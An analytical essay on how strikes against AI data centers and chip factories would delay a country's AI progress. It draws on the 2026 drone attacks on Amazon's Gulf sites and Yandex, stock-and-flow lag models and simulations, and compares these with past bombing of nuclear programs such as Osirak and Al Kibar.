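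But Yandex had reason to say this even if it wasn't true. Its customers were deciding whether to leave, and three days later it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. Admitting that the machines were ruined would also have shown Ukraine that the strikes had worked. In Yandex's favor, it admitted two weeks later that it had permanently lost customers' data, so it wasn't denying all damage. No outsider seems to have examined the supercomputers, so neither account should be treated as settled.

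Even undamaged chips can't train models while they are offline. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes Yandex as saying the computers would rejoin its infrastructure "once brought back online", so they were not running on October 26. Yandex doesn't appear to have announced a restart by early December. If they were still idle then, the strikes had stopped training on these machines for about two months, even if Yandex's account of the damage is accurate.

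This is a real delay for a company that wants to train language models, though Yandex can reduce it by starting from published weights, as it did with Alibaba's Qwen in 2025. The delay matters much less to the race between the leading powers. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global competition, and cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

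### What broke and what survived

| | Amazon in the Gulf | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | Structural, electrical and water damage | Two sites shut down and part of a third lost |
| Data kept in one place | Lost in Bahrain and in one UAE zone | 2.84% of cloud customers' data lost |
| Data with copies elsewhere | Survived | Survived |
| Servers and chips | Amazon is replacing damaged equipment but hasn't given amounts | Yandex lost an unknown number of servers but says its supercomputers survived |

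Both companies also still had engineers who knew how their systems fitted together, and Yandex's were soon working around the clock. Russia had lost many programmers since 2022 through emigration, not drone strikes.

An AI company should find it easier than a cloud company to protect its most valuable data. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers, who each decided whether to pay for backups, while an AI company makes that decision once. Its model weights are also small enough that it could keep a copy at every site it owns. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes, which is 1/25,000 of what Yandex's customers may have lost. Training data and the records of old experiments take up more room, but a company can copy those too.

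Chips are harder to protect, and the evidence from 2026 is weakest on this point. Amazon hasn't published a count of the chips it lost, and the only account of Yandex's supercomputers comes from Yandex.

### Why some recoveries took days and others months

Spare capacity explains much of the difference. If a company has N equally large and equally busy sites and loses k of them, each remaining site has to carry N / (N − k) times its old load to keep everything running.

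Yandex practiced for the loss of one site by regularly shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the load to the other five, according to BBC reporting cited by Meduza. If the sites had been equal, each of the five would have had to do 20% more work. In October, Yandex lost two whole sites and part of a third. If that part was half, the load on the rest would have risen by about 70%. After the third strike, Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode, which industry analyst Eldar Murtazin took to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity. For a company with 60 such sites, the same loss would have meant only about 4% more work for the others.

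Companies plan for the loss of one site because accidents rarely hit several at once. If three zones are each down one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, all three will be down together about one day in a million. But an enemy who can reach one zone can often reach another the same week. AWS said the damage in Bahrain had affected more zones than its backup arrangements could withstand. Yandex changed its user agreement on October 11 to say it wasn't liable for attacks with drones, missiles or other weapons.

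Yandex then found spare capacity outside the company. Moskva News Agency's *Восстановлен доступ к 96% хранящихся на «Яндекс Диске» данных*, a report on the return of the first 96% of files on Yandex Disk, quotes the company saying it was spreading the service over independent outside sites and returning files gradually to keep the service stable. Renting outside capacity works well for email and stored files, which ordinary servers can handle. It would work less well for a large training run, which needs thousands of advanced chips close together. A leading AI company would probably have to take those chips from its other work.

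When there is nothing left to rent or reassign, recovery depends on how fast the company can buy replacements. IT industry sources told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that deliveries could take up to six months, and that Yandex would find it nearly impossible to get much equipment before the end of 2026. Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026) adds that Yandex would be buying on the most expensive market in years. Sergei Kudryashov of the consultancy Strategy Partners said the worldwide shortage of computing power, especially of AI chips, began after Yandex built these data centers. Export controls make buying chips even harder, since Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022. A strike that destroys chips therefore does more lasting damage to a country under a chip embargo than to one that can order replacements.

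Amazon has plenty of money and faces no embargo, yet it hadn't fully restored any of the damaged zones after six months, probably because it makes little sense to rebuild a site that may be hit again. Bahrain lost its second zone a month after the first. In mid-October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Amazon could also wait because its customers had already moved. Its slow repair is therefore poor evidence of how quickly a company could rebuild a site it badly needed.

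### Small targets in wars already under way

Neither Iran nor Ukraine hit a site where a leading AI power trains its best models. The AWS sites mainly provided cloud services to customers in the region. Yandex's supercomputers did train language models, but the machines were small. The Insider puts their combined speed at about 50 petaflops on the standard supercomputer test, which corresponds to roughly 3,800 A100 chips or 1,200 H100s. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s.

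Small supercomputers are easier to recover after a strike because they are easier to move. Yandex says it got all three supercomputers out within 18 days of the first strike. A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the three work independently, so Yandex could put them in different places. A few thousand chips fit into several hundred servers, which a company can load onto trucks and install wherever it finds enough power and cooling. Moving a cluster of several hundred thousand chips would be much harder, and few other buildings could supply it with enough electricity.

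Both attackers were also already at war. Iran was under bombardment when it struck Amazon, and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion for more than four years. Each could bomb data centers without starting a new conflict. Bombing a rival's data center in peacetime would start one, so the attacks of 2026 don't show that a state would be willing to do it.

The wars' effect on recovery times is harder to judge. Continued danger slows rebuilding, and Russian data centers remained under attack. Within days of the third Yandex strike, Ukraine hit a data center that the bank Sberbank was building, and the news agency FederalPress describes mass attacks that continued into November. A company hit once in peacetime might rebuild faster. But both attackers used drones, which usually carry much smaller warheads than large missiles. An Iranian Shahed drone typically carries about 50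 kilograms of explosive, compared with about 450 for an American Tomahawk cruise missile. A heavier attack might have destroyed the chips as well as the power supply.

### Spreading out, digging in and hiding

The Gulf strikes also changed plans for data centers that Iran hadn't hit. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States launched a campus near Abu Dhabi that was to cover ten square miles and draw 5 gigawatts of power, more than any other AI site outside the United States. In March 2026 the Revolutionary Guard said that it considered Middle Eastern sites linked to 18 American technology companies legitimate targets. Iran has also explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, the first large computing cluster on the campus.

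By September the UAE was quietly revising the plan. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters so, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, describes the new design as a network of smaller, hardened sites. The Chinese news service Cailian Press gives more details from the Reuters report:

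- The first phase, a $30 billion project that includes the 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster, will probably go ahead on schedule with better protection against air attack.
- Most of the rest will probably go to several other places in the country.
- Officials are considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's.
- The new design includes interceptors for drones and missiles, and electronic jamming.
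- The builders may also use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling.

G42, the Emirati company that is building the campus, said that work was on schedule and that it kept the details under review.

Spreading a campus out limits what one attack can destroy. If the UAE divided its 5 gigawatts equally among five sites, an attack on one site would destroy at most 20% of the capacity. But each site needs its own power, cooling and air defenses, and distance makes it harder to use the chips together in one training run. Serving users is easier to divide, since different sites can handle different users' requests. So the UAE would lose less by spreading out if it mainly wanted to serve customers than if it wanted to train leading models.

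Russian companies are adapting too. Some data center operators have begun buying equipment to protect their power and cooling systems from drones, and Kommersant's sources expect them to raise cloud prices to cover the cost. Yandex has opened availability zones at secret locations and now makes backups by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

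Secrecy is useful to a company that can run its services from a few rooms in someone else's building, but much less useful for the largest AI sites. A campus that draws a gigawatt needs heavy power lines, big cooling plants and years of construction, all of which show up on satellite photographs. An attacker would have little trouble finding the campus, but might not know which buildings held the most important chips.

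## How long would strikes on computing capacity delay a superpower?

No country has attacked the computing capacity of the United States or China as a whole, so any estimate of the delay has to be calculated. Amazon and Yandex recovered from the strikes of 2026 largely by moving work to places the drones hadn't hit. A superpower that had lost most of its AI chips would have few such places left. But it would still have new chips on order, and at current growth rates a year of deliveries equals about one and a half times the compute the country had when the year began.

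### How new chips make up for lost ones

Suppose a country's compute doubles every T months. If it has one unit today, it expects to have 2^(t/T) units after t months. If an attack today destroys a fraction f of its chips but deliveries continue as planned, it will have 2^(t/T) − f units instead. It never gets the missing f back, but f soon becomes small compared with the new deliveries.

To turn this into a lag, find the time s at which the country would have had the same amount of compute without the attack. That is when 2^(s/T) = 2^(t/T) − f, which gives

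lag = t − s = −T · log2(1 − f · 2^(−t/T)).

If computing capacity doubles every 10 months (T = 10) and the attack destroys 90% of the chips, it immediately sets the country back 33 months. The delay shrinks to 8.6 months after ten months and 3.7 months after twenty.

A doubling time of ten months matches the *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. The forecast put growth in the world's compute at 2.25-fold a year through 2027. Actual growth has been a little faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales keep growing at that rate, the world's total compute soon will too, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year.

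| Time since the attack | 90% destroyed, T = 10 | 90% destroyed, T = 9 | 50% destroyed, T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 months behind | 30 | 9 |
| 10 months | 8.6 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| 20 months | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 30 months | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

With the nine-month doubling time, a country that loses 90% of its chips is back to its old total in a little over eight months. Recovery is this fast because most AI chips are new. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, chips shipped in the last two years make up a large majority of the world's compute. If the total doubles every nine months, their share is 84%.

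The formula gives a shorter delay for the United States than for China, because China can't order as many chips as it wants. If China's compute doubled only every 18 months, a 90% loss would leave it 25 months behind schedule after ten months and 14 months behind after twenty.

Growth in computing capacity could also slow for everyone. Epoch AI has seen some signs of a slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. An attack that ruined power supplies and half-built data centers along with the chips could leave new chips sitting in warehouses for lack of anywhere to install them.

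### From lost chips to lost progress

A country's AI progress depends on all the computing it does over time, including what it did before an attack. An attack that leaves it seven months behind in chips therefore won't necessarily delay its next model by seven months.

Suppose first that progress is proportional to compute. Without the attack, the country would have used (T / ln 2) · 2^(t/T) unit-months of compute by month t, counting from the distant past. The attack removes f units of capacity, so the loss by month t is ft unit-months. The lag in total compute used starts at zero, rises as the losses add up, and then falls as new deliveries outweigh them. It peaks T / ln 2 months after the attack, when the country has lost a fraction f/e of the total, where e is about 2.72. For a 90% strike and a nine-month doubling time, the lag peaks at 5.2 months, 13 months after the attack.

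Researchers also get diminishing returns from chips, so progress slows by a smaller proportion than the share of chips lost. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of pauses in AI development, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so a program with a tenth of its chips still works at about a third of its old pace. A capability expected in twelve months would then arrive just under four months late.

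Other models give compute more weight. A modified version of the AI Futures Model, which comes from the forecasting group behind AI 2027, estimates that a permanent tenfold cut in a company's research compute would slow its progress about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The company would have fewer chips for experiments, for AI systems that do research, and for training the final model, and these losses multiply. But a single strike would not cut compute permanently, and the worst of the slowdown would be over within a year.

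Both approaches treat progress as smooth, but training runs need many chips at once. If the next model required half of the country's pre-attack compute and only a tenth were left, the country would have to wait more than four months to start. It could run smaller experiments while it waited, but it would have to train on whatever chips had arrived and leave its customers with very little compute.

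### A simulation of larger attacks

A published simulation of attacks on American and Chinese compute covers more ambitious campaigns. It takes its growth rate from AI 2027's forecast and uses Epoch AI's data on large clusters to divide the world's compute between the two countries and among their data centers. China's share falls from 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the attack, as smuggling and foreign rentals decline. The simulation then uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to estimate how compute translates into better algorithms. An attack reduces a country's compute, which slows its research, and the delay is the extra time the country takes to reach a milestone such as superintelligence.

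| Attack | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, against chips | Destroys 50% to 90% of existing compute once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, against factories | Stops more than 90% of new production for years | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Does both at once | A similar peak, but the attack stays effective until later |
| Maximal | Does both, then keeps destroying 90% of the new compute each month | By far the longest delay |

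The result for one-off strikes on chips matches the formula. Even a country that loses 90% of its compute soon has more than it had before the strike, as long as it keeps paying for new data centers.

The maximal attack works so well because the losses multiply. If a tenth of production survives and a tenth of those chips survive in use, the country gets only 1% of the new compute it planned. In one run of the simulation, cutting the leading laboratory's present and future compute by 90% and attacking the factories delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years. The delay shrank to six months when the attack came just before the end of training. The attacker has to keep bombing a nuclear power for years, so the attack is ongoing degradation rather than a single delay.

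In every version, the length of the delay depends on when the attack comes. No simulated attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years, because by then the country has most of the chips it needs and its algorithms are improving very fast. An attacker would do best to strike years earlier, but that is when it has the least evidence that a strike is worth the risk. The simulated campaigns, with several dozen targets, are also much larger than the handful of drone strikes in 2026.

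Some of the forecast's inputs have proved fairly accurate. Epoch AI's estimate that China has about 10% of the world's compute falls within the simulated range. Compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, faster than the 2.25-fold forecast, which would make a one-off strike matter even less.

The simulation also assumes, less plausibly, that the country spends whatever it takes to stay on its original schedule. Investors might refuse to fund data centers that an enemy had just shown it could destroy, and insurers might refuse to cover them. The government would probably step in if it thought superintelligence was close, but it would also be paying for a war. The simulation leaves out the loss of researchers and the wider economic damage too. For these reasons, the delays could be longer than it predicts.

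The three-year limit depends mostly on what happens once AI systems can do all the research on AI software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* explains this with a number, r, for the returns to software research. Each improvement makes the AI researchers better but leaves harder ideas to find, and adding more researchers in parallel helps less and less. With a fixed number of chips, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

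In the first case, a struck country needs only enough chips to keep the process going, so destroying 90% of its chips near the end would cause little delay. In the second, it has to wait for new hardware, and an attack on the factories could delay it by much more than three years. Forethought also expects r to fall as software approaches the limits of what a given chip can do. Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so r is a guess, and a state that planned to strike at the last minute would be relying on that guess.

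### Pooling the surviving chips

A struck country can recover some of its lost ground in weeks, without buying anything, if the government gives other companies' surviving chips to the leading developer. In the simulation, that developer gets 90% of the surviving chips and uses them all for research.

Suppose the leading developer used a quarter of the country's AI compute before the attack, and that the attack hit all companies equally.

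| Share of national compute destroyed | Leader's compute without pooling | Leader's compute with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% of its old level | 180% |
| 75% | 25% | 90% |
| 90% | 10% | 36% |

An attacker would have to destroy more than 72% of the country's chips before the leader was any worse off. The leader could also stop serving customers and use all its remaining chips for research. If it had been using 37% of its chips to serve customers, as it does at the start of the simulation, it would still have 57% of its old research compute after a strike that destroyed 90% of the country's chips.

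In the simulation, pooling nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack. An attack on only the factories can backfire, because all the existing chips survive and a frightened government may give the leading laboratory more of them than the laboratory would otherwise have bought. For instance, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow the American program might speed it up.

However, pooling chips offsets an attack only to the extent that the attack causes the pooling. A government could pool its chips without being attacked, and if it was going to do so anyway, the attack still has its full effect.

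China may already be starting to concentrate its chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that Beijing will group them in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one laboratory comes close to matching American training runs. This would help China in the race, but it would leave fewer spare chips for an emergency and put more of them in the same place.

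The United States has a larger reserve for now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI compute is probably outside the top laboratories, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's AI chips at any one time. Outsiders know little about who uses how much compute. Epoch AI began tracking this only in September 2026, for five leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*).

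The reserve could shrink, since Epoch AI also thinks the top laboratories may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. If the leader already used 60% of the country's chips and a strike destroyed 90% of them nationwide, pooling the surviving chips would leave it with 15% of its old compute instead of 10%, a gain that would barely justify the effort.

Pooled chips are also less useful than the same number of matching chips in one place, because they are of different makes and the connections between them are often slow. A company can use them to run thousands of separate experiments or AI researchers, but can't easily use them for one huge training run. In the simulation, the government finishes pooling chips in the month of the attack. A real government would first have to find the legal authority and then decide which banks, hospitals and software companies would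 lose their AI services.

### Destroying chip factories

An attack on chip factories works slowly. The target loses no computing capacity on the first day, but its lag grows as the expected chips fail to arrive. The same stock-and-flow method shows how this differs from an attack on data centers. The comparison assumes a doubling time of nine months and that each attack removes 90% of the data centers or factories it is aimed at. It also assumes that the surviving factories keep expanding at the old rate, which favors the target.

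| Time since the attack | Chips destroyed | Production destroyed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months behind | 0 | 30 |
| 10 months | 7.0 | 8.6 | 30 |
| 20 months | 2.8 | 16 | 30 |
| 30 months | 1.2 | 22 | 30 |

After one doubling time, losing chip production sets a country back more than losing its existing chips. A state that feared a rival would reach superintelligence in five years would therefore gain more time by destroying the rival's chip factories. If it feared this would happen in five months, destroying the factories would gain it almost no time, because the chips the rival needed would already be running.

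The chip supply chain is far more concentrated than the data centers it supplies. TSMC makes the leading American AI chips and does most of the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. ASML delivers only a few dozen extreme ultraviolet machines a year. A company that loses a data center can rent space from a competitor, but chip designers have few other manufacturers to use if TSMC can't produce.

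The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build. TSMC's first advanced factory in the United States took about four and a half years from its announcement in May 2020 to mass production in late 2024. If production stopped completely and then resumed at the old level and growth rate, the country's compute would be set back by exactly the length of the stoppage, so a three-to-five-year rebuild would mean a delay of 36 to 60 months.

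This is probably too long if part of the industry survived. Factories in other countries could switch from phone chips to AI chips, since a government at war would care more about AI chips. A damaged factory can also recover much faster than a destroyed one. When a fire in March 2021 ruined about two dozen machines at a Japanese factory belonging to Renesas, which makes chips for cars, production restarted within a month and was back to normal after about three. But Renesas could get help from equipment makers all over the world. If several advanced factories needed new machines at once, they would have to wait in line for ASML's machines, and the delay would be far longer if ASML's own production had stopped.

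Attacking TSMC would also hurt the attacker. Most new AI compute goes to the United States, and nearly all of it runs on chips made in Taiwan, so an American attack would make no sense. China would lose fewer chips, but it also depends on TSMC, which makes most of the chips that smugglers bring into China and that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's electronics industry also puts Taiwanese chips in many of the phones and computers it exports.

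China would be left with what Huawei and SMIC can make, assuming the United States didn't attack SMIC in return. The United States would keep everything it had already installed. ChinaTalk puts the world total at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and the United States has about 72% of that, or some 14 million. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 in 2026, and would need 16 years at that rate to produce 14 million. Its output would presumably grow, but part of its current output depends on foreign memory that might no longer arrive. So China could stop the growth of American compute and still be far behind for years.

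A third country without a leading AI program would have less compute to lose, but it would still lose access to chips for other uses. It would also have attacked Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands rather than the state it was trying to slow down, which would give several governments a reason to retaliate.

### Better algorithms as a substitute for chips

Developers also get more out of each chip as their methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training a model of a given quality takes about a sixth as much compute each year as it did the year before. At that rate, a country that lost nine tenths of its chips and received no new ones could match its old results after about 15 months (log(10) / log(6) years).

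If an attack left a superpower with a tenth of its chips, and its algorithms became six times as efficient each year, it would take about 15 months to regain the capability it had on the day of the attack. Without the attack, it would have made the same improvements and had ten times as many chips to use them on. Better algorithms still shorten the delay, because when overall progress is faster, a given loss of chips sets the country back by less time. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, the two together grow 15-fold. A lasting tenfold shortage of chips then causes a delay of about ten months, compared with 30 months if progress depended only on chips.

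China offers a rough test of this arithmetic. It has about a seventh of America's compute, which should put it nearly nine months behind, and its actual lag since 2023 has averaged seven months. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* implies a longer delay from having fewer chips, equating a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years.

All these figures assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same speed after the attack. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives reasons to believe this and reasons to doubt it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each. About 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could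 perform that many in three months. If the United States lost 90% of the 14 million H100-equivalents above, it would still have 1.4 million, enough for more than 40 such training runs at once.

But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Before a company can train a model efficiently, it tries many ideas that fail, and those experiments need chips. After a strike, the final training run might be easier than the research leading up to it. If Gan's rule holds and a tenfold loss of compute cuts the pace of research to a third, making up for the loss through better algorithms alone would take about 49 months instead of 15. With a sixfold slowdown, it would take more than seven years. New chip deliveries would greatly shorten both times, which is another reason attacks on factories do more lasting damage than attacks on chips.

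The sixfold rate may be out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain analyzed it for the AI evaluation organization METR (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) and found that, on a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

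If this pace came from better methods and continued, losing chips would set a country back by much less time than the sixfold rate implies. The record doesn't separate the effects of methods and hardware, though. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained on chips it hadn't been using for this purpose. If so, the jump was a one-time catch-up that came partly from having plenty of compute, and a country that had just lost its chips couldn't repeat it.

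Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured a much slower rate by experiment. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. Together, the two made training 44 times as efficient, which is slightly less than a doubling every year. At this rate, a tenfold loss of compute would take about 44 months to make up.

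That figure is probably too low for a leading company. The experiment used tiny models, although some improvements help only large ones, and it left out secret methods and the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. The experiment also suggests that much of the progress is in the data, which a company can copy to another building before anyone attacks. An attack on chips can slow further progress, but it can't undo improvements a program has already made.

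China's example may also make progress with few chips look easier than it would be for the United States, because Chinese laboratories can learn from the models ahead of them. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower that is six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress this way and the rest from its own research. It has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. An American program hit by strikes would have nobody ahead of it to learn from until China overtook it.

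## What did bombing do to nuclear programs?

Attacks on a superpower's computing capacity have only been modeled, but states have been bombing nuclear programs since the Second World War. The results have varied widely. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq may have led to a bigger program than the one it hit. Syria made no known attempt to rebuild after Israel's 2007 raid. The strikes on Iran since June 2025 have done great damage, but inspectors can't get in to measure it.

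### How far the comparison goes

Like an AI program, a nuclear program needs large sites, specialized equipment and skilled people, and rivals may fear that its success will permanently shift the balance of power. There have also been more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states that didn't have the bomb, by Fuhrmann's count in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

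Nuclear programs differ from AI programs in some important ways. Fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb, is scarce. A state has to make every kilogram in a plant that took years to build, so production stops if an attacker destroys the only plant. AI chips also have to be made in plants that take years to build, but a company can copy its methods and trained models.

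A bomb program also serves only the government, which can cancel it without anyone else losing a service. Because AI serves a whole economy, data center owners would have commercial reasons to rebuild even if the government lost interest. An attack on data centers would also hurt far more people, which makes retaliation more likely.

Finally, the United States and China have nuclear weapons, which none of the states in Fuhrmann's count had. President Kennedy seriously considered using force against China's program before its first nuclear test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but neither country attacked. Iraq did fire Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but they landed far from the target.

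### When states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for a pattern in states' decisions about whether to attack nuclear programs. They studied every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons. Serious consideration included, for example, cases where a leader authorized a strike that never took place or asked another country to join one.

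Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical analysis found that past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target, and conflicting foreign policy interests each made an attack or a serious plan more likely. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation didn't seem to deter attackers. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past conflict. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't test whether the explanation is right.

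Individual cases suggest that fear of the consequences does deter some attacks. Fuhrmann writes that India refrained from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation, and that the United States decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because the military consequences looked too severe. With so few attacks on record, a statistical test could easily miss this effect.

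In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. Israel and Iran first attacked each other's territory openly in April 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites 14 months later, which fits the theory that open war makes such an attack more likely. By comparison, the United States and China haven't fought each other since the Korean War.

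### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Saboteurs destroyed its core in France in April 1979, just before delivery. This delayed the project by six months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak*. Iranian jets caused minor damage to the site in September 1980. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating.

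Reiter reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay from the Osiraq bombing at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who served on the US National Security Council, argued that even a shorter delay was enough. Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991, and on this view its defeat made the delay permanent.

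Reiter doubts there was much to delay, because Osirak was badly suited to making plutonium. Estimates of its output varied greatly. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium, which Osirak would have taken the following times to produce if nobody had interfered.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
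| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years was more likely. Somebody would probably have interfered, too. To get enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without anyone noticing, even though French technicians worked at the reactor every day and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were to visit as often as every two weeks. If France had found out, it could have stopped supplying fuel. Reiter adds that Iraq still hadn't worked out how to build the weapon itself by 1991, so it probably wouldn't have had a bomb by then even without the raid.

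Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a secret weapons program, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer explains that Iraq had wanted Osirak mainly for the know-how, which it could have used later if it got a better, uninspected reactor.

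Sources disagree about whether Iraq had a nuclear weapons program before 1981. In 1975 Saddam Hussein publicly called buying the reactor the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. The Iraqi scientist Khidhir Hamza wrote that Saddam ordered a bomb in December 1979, but a former colleague and two former weapons inspectors have accused Hamza of exaggerating or of having little to do with weapons research.

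The expansion after the raid is better established. Saddam brought the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar back from detention in September 1981 to work on the program, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught Iraq to scatter and disguise its sites, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the building standing. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar estimated that they would be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough material for one bomb.

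An attack can backfire if the target works enough faster afterward. Suppose the target has *w* months of work left, the attack adds *d* months, and the target then works *k* times as fast as before. It now needs (*w* + *d*) / *k* months, which is less than *w* if *k* is greater than 1 + *d*/*w*. If a program has ten years of work left and a raid adds three, the target has to work only 30% faster to finish on the original date.

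Iraq's nuclear staff grew more than 17-fold, so the raid on Osirak could have sped up the program even if most of the extra effort was wasted. But the raid can't account for all the growth. Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988, and it sped up its work again after invading Kuwait in 1990. The expansion also took time. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the Duelfer Report, an American investigation after the 2003 invasion, which dates Iraq's turn to secret enrichment to the mid-1980s. The raid probably delayed Iraq's reactor route to a bomb by a few years and gave it a reason to try harder at enrichment.

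### Iraq after 1991

By the 1991 Gulf War, one raid could no longer have destroyed Iraq's nuclear program, and even a six-week bombing campaign left much of it intact. The American target list contained two nuclear sites at the start of the war, but inspectors later found more than 20. Fuhrmann notes that many of the bombs also missed.

Iraq's defeat led to the dismantling of its nuclear program, which the bombing had not achieved. The ceasefire terms that the UN Security Council set in April 1991 required Iraq to give up the program and let inspectors search for it. Iraq resisted, and in June its soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment. But the inspectors kept finding sites, and in 1992 they supervised the demolition of Al Atheer, where Iraq had planned to design and build its weapons. By early 1994 they had sent the last of Iraq's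 bomb-grade uranium abroad. A trade embargo made it harder for Iraq to buy replacements.

The United States also used force to back up the inspections. In January 1993, after Iraq obstructed them, American cruise missiles hit the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, which the Gulf War had left mostly intact. Fuhrmann writes that the strike significantly curtailed one of Iraq's two main enrichment methods.

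The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq again. After the 2003 invasion, the Duelfer Report concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. So the setback lasted at least 12 years, even though most of the scientists were alive and still had their expertise. But once the inspectors had gone, nobody outside Iraq could be sure the program was still inactive, and the Bush administration went to war partly because it wrongly believed the program had restarted.

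### Al Kibar, 2007

Syria was secretly building a reactor at Al Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, with North Korean help. Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but too damaging politically, so Israel carried out the bombing in September 2007, before the reactor began operating. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and bulldozed the ruins. Inspectors found traces of uranium there the next year.

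The CIA's director said in 2008 that Syria's reactor could have made enough plutonium for one or two bombs within a year of reaching full operation. Syria would also have needed a plant to extract the plutonium, and American intelligence hadn't found one. No official seems to have published an estimate of how long the bombing delayed the program. Syria isn't known to have built another reactor before Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, 17 years after the bombing.

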